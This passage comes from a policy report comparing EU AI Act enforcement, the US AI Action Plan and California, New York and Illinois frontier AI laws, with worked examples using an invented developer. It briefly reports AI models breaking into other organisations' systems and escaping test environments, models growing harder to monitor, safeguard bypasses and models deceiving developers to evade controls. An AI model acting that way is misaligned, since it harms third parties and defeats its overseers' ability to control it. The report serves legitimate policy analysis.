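xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to demonstrate in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. This is a revealing choice, because the chapter that xAI accepted is the one that covers the most demanding duties.

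Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them, and he cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked for a pause.

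The Commission answered that the Act would bind Meta whether or not it signed the Code. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that companies outside the Code would have to prove compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny. Under the Commission's guidelines, published the same day as Kaplan's announcement, the AI Office may send these companies more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about how they comply. It may also treat signatories' commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

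Meta stayed under the same law when it refused to sign the Code and gave up an easier way of proving compliance, so refusing to sign is not regulatory arbitrage. Meta did gain room to argue about what the law requires, for instance on outside evaluators, and its public refusal put pressure on the Commission. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

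### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish providers for breaking them. The AI Office used that year to discuss each provider's practices informally, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It intends to continue these dialogues and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access through an interface or to the source code. It can do this if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious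 risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers, like the duties, apply wherever a provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. It can impose the same fines for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

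Suppose Halden had a worldwide turnover of €200 million last year and earned a tenth of it in the EU. Three per cent of €200 million is €6 million, so the €15 million figure applies. That is 7.5% of Halden's worldwide turnover and three-quarters of what it earned in Europe. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion and the same European share, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

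or 30% of its European sales. The percentage takes over from the fixed sum at a turnover of €500 million. These are ceilings, and the Commission has to take account of the gravity and duration of the infringement.

Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company that makes less than 3% of its sales in Europe could in principle be fined more than a year's European revenue. Such a company has the most reason to withhold a model from the EU if it doubts that it can comply.

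Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines, the Commission does not expect them to retrain these models, or to reconstruct information about training data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The extension covers Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The extra time gives developers little lasting benefit because it does not apply to their newer models.

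### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Some accounts, including a law-firm article on Mondaq, date the requests to 29 August. That cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

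The requests covered safety and transparency. The AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. According to Mondaq, the Office also wrote about transparency to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. It told them to produce the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. AFP and Borak both give "more than 30" as the total number of companies contacted on all subjects, so it is unclear how many received only the transparency questions.

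The Commission did not name the recipients at first, though Borak reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Virkkunen said that the Commission had required information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms she did not name, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This matters for claims that the Act handicaps Western developers against Chinese ones, because the Commission has at least begun to apply the same rules to both.

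The AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company can decline to answer a simple request, Mondaq explains. But Article 101 makes ignoring an Article 91 request punishable, so a model provider would be unwise to rely on the heading. No provider seems to have done so. Virkkunen said on 9 November that all the companies had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

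### How well providers follow the data-summary duty

The training-data summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check because it must be public. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries as enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and estimates that about 20 models lacked one, excluding older models that have until 2027. AIAL graded 38 of the summaries, and most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

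The summaries were hard to find and often vague. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not specify which version. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for the most heavily used domains. Google published one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that showed important differences between related models.

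Some of the gaps may be lawful. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that OpenAI might not need a second one if Sol is built on Luna. The grades also reflect the researchers' reading of what "sufficiently detailed" means, and no court has interpreted the phrase.

The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none for the models recently released by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. The duty applies to open-weight models too, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover it. If those companies placed their models on the EU market after August 2025, they are breaking the rule rather than engaging in arbitrage, since they have arranged nothing to bring their models under a lighter one. But they gain much the same advantage when the Commission doesn't enforce the duty against foreign companies.

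### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more questions, according to Virkkunen in DN. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the AI Office's approach to October, but its sources are anonymous, while Virkkunen gave her date on the record three days after the letters went out. The AI Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also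 asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The scientific panel helped to write the questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, who advise the AI Office.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and still had no complete picture. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a short reporting deadline helps only when a company monitors its systems well enough to notice an incident.

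Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents reveal a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it covers risks that stem from a model's development. The exclusion is also weaker for tests on a model that is already on sale.

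If the lawyers are right, a developer can test unreleased models anywhere, including inside the EU, without triggering these duties, so it has no need to move its tests to avoid them. On the Commission's view, the duties apply even to testing in Texas if the effects reach Europe.

### Staff and formal proceedings

The AI Office is small for this work. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office can also draw on the scientific panel and on tips from whistleblowers and from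 companies that build on the models.

In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Forty specialists can read safety reports from a dozen leading developers, but repeating the tests would take far more people and computing power. For now, the AI Office will probably have to trust much of what it reads.

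By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against a model provider or fined one. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the second set of questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

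## What the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains

The White House published America's AI Action Plan, a 28-page set of recommendations to federal agencies, on 23 July 2025. It proposes more than 90 actions but, unlike the EU AI Act, does not by itself impose legal duties on AI developers.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the plan's contents "policy recommendations". *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, calls them "nonbinding policy goals", and another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the initiatives cannot move forward until agencies act on them. The plan can still matter a great deal to developers, because federal agencies control contracts, grants, permits and export licences.

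### Federal rules, state rules and federal contracts

The plan has three pillars, and most of the deregulation is in the first, on innovation. The White House wanted its Office of Science and Technology Policy to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back. It also wanted the Office of Management and Budget to work with federal agencies to revise or repeal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI.

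There was little left to repeal for developers of the most capable models, because President Trump had already revoked the 2023 order that required reports on the largest training runs. The proposed review of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could do more for individual companies. It covers investigations begun under President Biden, as well as past orders and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". Relaxing a settlement would directly relieve the company it binds.

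The plan makes two proposals on state AI laws. The first is that agencies awarding discretionary AI-related funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules could make that funding less effective. The White House adds that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. It does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, and TechTarget quoted an observer who could not work out which funding the proposal covered. The second proposal is for the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

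Both ideas are milder than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. A state that loses a grant keeps its law, and developers still have to obey it.

The White House wants federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". One of the three executive orders that President Trump signed the same day makes this a requirement.

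### Open-weight models and safety research

The White House treats open-weight models as a national asset. It argues that startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data can run them privately, and that American open models could become global standards. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights. It proposes to support open models indirectly, by giving startups and academics cheaper access to computing power and by leading a federal effort to get small businesses to use open models.

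The plan does not recommend that developers test models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights. The EU AI Act's exemptions for open models, by contrast, do not cover models classed as posing systemic risk.

The first pillar also includes some safety research. The White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a defence research programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust against attack. It also suggests, without setting a date, that regulators explore using model evaluations when they apply existing law, which would give test results some legal weight.

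### Data centres, exports and export controls

The second pillar is about building data centres, chip factories and power supplies. For developers, the main changes would be faster environmental permits and access to federal land. The White House also wants security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work. It wants agencies to add AI to their existing plans for responding to cyber incidents, but developers would not have to report incidents.

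The third pillar combines export promotion with export controls. The White House wants to sell the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, while keeping advanced chips from China and other adversaries. The plan, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes verifying the location of chips, monitoring where buyers divert them, and controlling more of the components used in chip-making machines. If allies fill the gap with their own exports, it recommends that the United States consider tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It also advises diplomats to argue against burdensome AI rules in international bodies.

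Export controls are the part of the plan already backed by binding law. The Commerce Department can tighten them without a new statute, and a company that violates them commits an offence. But the plan's export-control proposals cover chips and chipmaking equipment, and include no safety test for models.

The plan's firmest safety recommendation applies to all institutions that receive federal research funding, not to AI developers. These institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than take the institutions' word for it. The aim is that someone who learns from an AI model how to make a pathogen could not obtain the ingredients.

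### What CAISI does

The plan gives the main role in testing frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same: testing how useful models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons.

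The plan asks CAISI to evaluate American frontier models in partnership with their developers and to examine Chinese models for censorship, hidden backdoors and other security problems. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the plan. The agreements let government experts test models before release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

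CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. That total includes evaluations from before the plan, and it does not indicate whether any of them changed or delayed a release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to block a model.

CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed a law establishing it. Collin Burns lost his post as director after four days in 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Developers therefore have little basis for predicting how strict American testing will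 be in two years.

### The three executive orders

President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. Unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies. Only one also sets a requirement for developers, which it imposes through federal contracts.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), speeds up permits for data centres. A data centre can qualify if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, or if its backer has committed at least $500 million and the centre is large enough to meet the order's definition. Agencies must look for financial support for these projects, simplify environmental reviews and offer federal sites. Companies can choose whether to apply for these benefits.

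Executive Order 14320 creates the American AI Exports Program. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies propose packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and insurance. Joining is voluntary, and participants must still comply with export controls.

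The neutrality rule is in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order specifically names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude.

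Suppose Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, sells its model to a US government department. Once the budget office has issued its guidance, the department has to write both principles into new contracts. If Halden breaks those terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the department can end the contract and charge Halden the cost of removing the model. The guidance must let Halden show compliance on ideology by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. Halden should not have to hand over the model's weights unless that is unavoidable. National security systems can also be exempted.

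The neutrality order requires nothing of Halden if it sells nothing to the federal government. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. But the government can still use contracts to put strong pressure on its suppliers. In a dispute that did not arise from the order, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian".

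### What the government had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the most detailed account of the plan's progress. The think tank divided the plan into 103 recommendations and checked the public evidence for each up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33, which may include work that is not public.

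"Completed" means only that an agency produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a programme. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of finished data centres, trained workers or signed export deals. The table gives the recommendations most relevant to developers, mainly as they stood at that date.

| Recommendation | What followed | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask which federal rules hinder AI | The science office issued its request in September 2025 | Begun |
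| Weigh a state's AI rules when awarding money | An order of December 2025 linked grants to a review of state laws | Overtaken by a wider federal campaign |
| Require ideological neutrality in procurement | Executive Order 14319 made it a rule for agencies | Adopted |
| Create a financial market for computing power | No federal market; private firms announced their own financing plans | Stalled |
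| Give researchers access to computing power | A national programme had supported more than 600 research teams | Partly carried out |
| Test American frontier models | CAISI had agreements with five leading developers | Under way |
| Test Chinese models | CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute | Carried out, with more to come |
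| Speed up data-centre permits | Two projects had entered a fast-track process | Begun; no proof yet of shorter waits |
| Export American AI packages | Companies sent 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had named no winners | Partly carried out |
| Tighten chip export controls | The administration had made no major revision to Biden-era controls | Stalled |
| Enforce screening of DNA orders | No new government-wide enforcement mechanism was public | Stalled |

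Security policy changed most. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (July 2026), Whitford and Dress found that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

In June 2026 the administration used an export control to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system. According to the Wilson Center, it acted after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the company's safeguards. The control restricted a leading American model, although the administration's plan was to export American AI as widely as possible.

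President Trump also signed Executive Order 14409 that month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and models that pass a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to their first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of national-security testing, but under this order the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

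Reports in May said the administration was considering compulsory review before release, but the June order kept participation voluntary. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, which covers hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document, the test measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

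### One developer under the Act and the plan

Suppose Halden trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and sells it in both the EU and the United States. The Action Plan has no compute threshold. The revoked 2023 order would not have required a report on this training run either, because its reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP.

| Subject | What the EU AI Act obliges Halden to do | What the US Action Plan does |
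| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to government | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will | Nothing |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Has CAISI test models in partnership with developers |
| Severe risks | Assess and reduce them | Proposes research on control and robustness |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the AI Office without undue delay | Has agencies improve their own response plans |
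| Security | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Has agencies help American developers guard against theft |
| Training data | Publish a summary and adopt a copyright policy | Requires nothing of a private developer |
| Open weights | Meet the systemic-risk duties even if it releases the weights | Encourages open models and leaves the decision to Halden |
| Ideological neutrality | Nothing comparable | Makes it a condition of selling language models to federal agencies |
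| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None; a supplier can lose its federal contract under the companion order |

If Halden moved to Texas but kept selling in Europe, it would still have to meet the requirements in the EU column. The American column does not list everything Halden must do in the United States, because some states have their own laws.

### A removal of barriers, or a missing check

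Business groups welcomed the plan. In statements that the American Presidency Project reproduces, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, praised it for removing roadblocks, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, liked its support for infrastructure and training. The case for the plan goes beyond a wish for fewer rules, because it kept the government's testing centre and gave it more work, and the leading American developers agreed to take part. The developers might be less willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed if the testers could fine them.

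The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, also has reservations about the plan. *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* notes that it departs from a purely free-market approach by giving agencies broad discretion on politically sensitive matters. Companies could find the neutrality rule harder to predict than an ordinary technical standard.

Critics object that a developer can refuse a test, or release a model after a bad result, without breaking any rule in the plan. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026, the EU's AI Office could demand answers by law. The plan gave American agencies no such power, so they had to rely on other laws or on the companies' cooperation. The later cyber tests have not resolved this objection. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the tests are less credible because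 one agency writes the standard and judges the results with no outside check. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

The two sides mostly agree about what the plan contains but disagree about whether voluntary testing will work when a developer has a valuable model ready and the testers find something seriously wrong with it. The number of agreements and completed evaluations provides little evidence on that question. A case in which a developer delayed or changed a release because of a government test, or refused to, would be better evidence.

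## What binds frontier developers in the United States

The US government tests frontier models only if their developers agree, but companies that train the largest models have binding duties under state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act on frontier models, and California's has applied since January 2026. The Trump administration has tried for more than a year to displace state AI laws, but all three acts remained law as of early December 2026.

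### Three acts with the same trigger

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states borrowed much of it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding these duties by training its model in a small subsidiary.

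New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test that limited it to models with more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The $500 million revenue test replaced the cost test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same two figures as New York's final version.

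The table compares the main terms. The New York deadline and fines are those Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025. The Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the Illinois reporting deadline comes from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage.

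| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
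| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

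The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. The internal-use summaries can cover a model that has never been on sale, whereas the EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

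SB 53 lets a developer choose the risk thresholds in its own safety framework and sets no minimum level of safety. The developer can later change those thresholds, or even weaken them, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. But it can be fined for breaking the framework it has published.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had nothing to report under this definition when their models broke into other organisations' systems in tests. The most likely ground for a report would be that a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a report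 of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Frontier developers with lower revenue have fewer duties under SB 53. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the act's whistleblower protections. But the act's civil fines apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against a smaller company that failed to report an incident.

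Illinois goes further by requiring an audit. Under the pre-passage text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and give it unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Such an audit could reveal that a company ignores its own framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough.

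As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a separate bill, AB 1405, would have created a state register of AI auditors.

The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would be at least 15 times as high. A developer could easily lose more than $1 million by delaying a popular model for a day, so the state acts probably depend more on publicity and companies' reluctance to be caught breaking the law than on the fines.

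### Whether leaving a state would help

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where it is based or where the training took place, so a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would still meet the definition. A court might refuse to apply the act to a company with no connection to California, but a company that still had customers there would have a much weaker argument for exemption.

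New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that Illinois's act likewise applies even if only part of the activity takes place in the state. A company that trains its model in Texas and sells access to it in Chicago would therefore have to comply with Illinois's act. To avoid either state's act, a company would have to keep its model out of that state altogether.

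The three states together have about a fifth of the US population, so leaving all of them would cost far more than complying. Leaving would also be nearly impossible for the developer of an open-weight model, because it cannot control where people run the copies they download. Staying below 10^26 operations is the surest way to avoid all three acts. Staying below $500 million in revenue avoids most of the duties, but few companies would turn down revenue for that reason.

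### One model below the American trigger and one above it

Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and Halden has to meet the resulting duties unless it can rebut that presumption. The compute threshold in the three state acts is 10^26 FLOP, twice what Halden used, so none of them applies to the model, whatever Halden's revenue.

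Halden's next model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the state threshold. The EU duties stay the same, but the state duties now also depend on Halden's revenue.

| Model | Halden's revenue | EU | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Any | Systemic-risk duties | None under SB 53 | None under either act |
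| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic model report, incident reports | Lighter duties |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Also a framework and risk summaries | Fuller duties, with Illinois audits from 2028 |

EU and US rules therefore differ most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that a little over half of the models above the EU threshold will be in this range at the end of 2028. A company whose largest model is in this range could avoid frontier rules by selling only in the United States.

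The EU and the states also count compute differently. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission counts. Suppose Halden uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on its main training run, 6 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and another 6 × 10^24 on training with that data. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, but 9.6 × 10^25 without the data generation, just under the state threshold. California might read its act more broadly, but as the act is written, Halden would have a reasonable case that it falls below the threshold.

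California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions and recommend any updates by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### The federal effort to displace state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but this generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The administration first sought an act of Congress, but the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the 2025 budget bill.

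President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme, as Broadband Breakfast reports. This funding condition was more specific than the Action Plan's advice to consider a state's rules when awarding funds. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected within days.

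The administration put pressure on state legislators too. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill was later defeated. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced in May before any court had ruled. Letters and lawsuits can evidently have an effect without a legal victory, although neither case shows how much the federal pressure mattered compared with local opposition.

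The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed another legal route to preemption on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would in any case give only the agency's view, which would not override a state law unless a court accepted it.

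Congress could settle the question. In March the White House asked it for a single national standard. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to a three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast.

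The two members' FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would matter most to the three state acts. It would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for developers to disclose risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits, which is most of what the state acts cover. Trahan's November outline would reverse much of that by letting states keep stricter rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

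Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting requirements could drive some services out of difficult states. This worry is reasonable for companies that use AI in hiring or run chatbots for children, where state rules vary a lot, but weaker for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier acts as sharing one core template, so much of the work a company does to comply with one will also help it comply with the others.

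At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to stopping the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

By early December Congress had passed no preemption statute, and the courts had not settled whether the administration's legal theories could override a state AI law. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a broader task force, which took over the work of the earlier one and would coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

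SB 53 lets California designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the designated standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but in the pre-passage text the federal standard must also require independent audits.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

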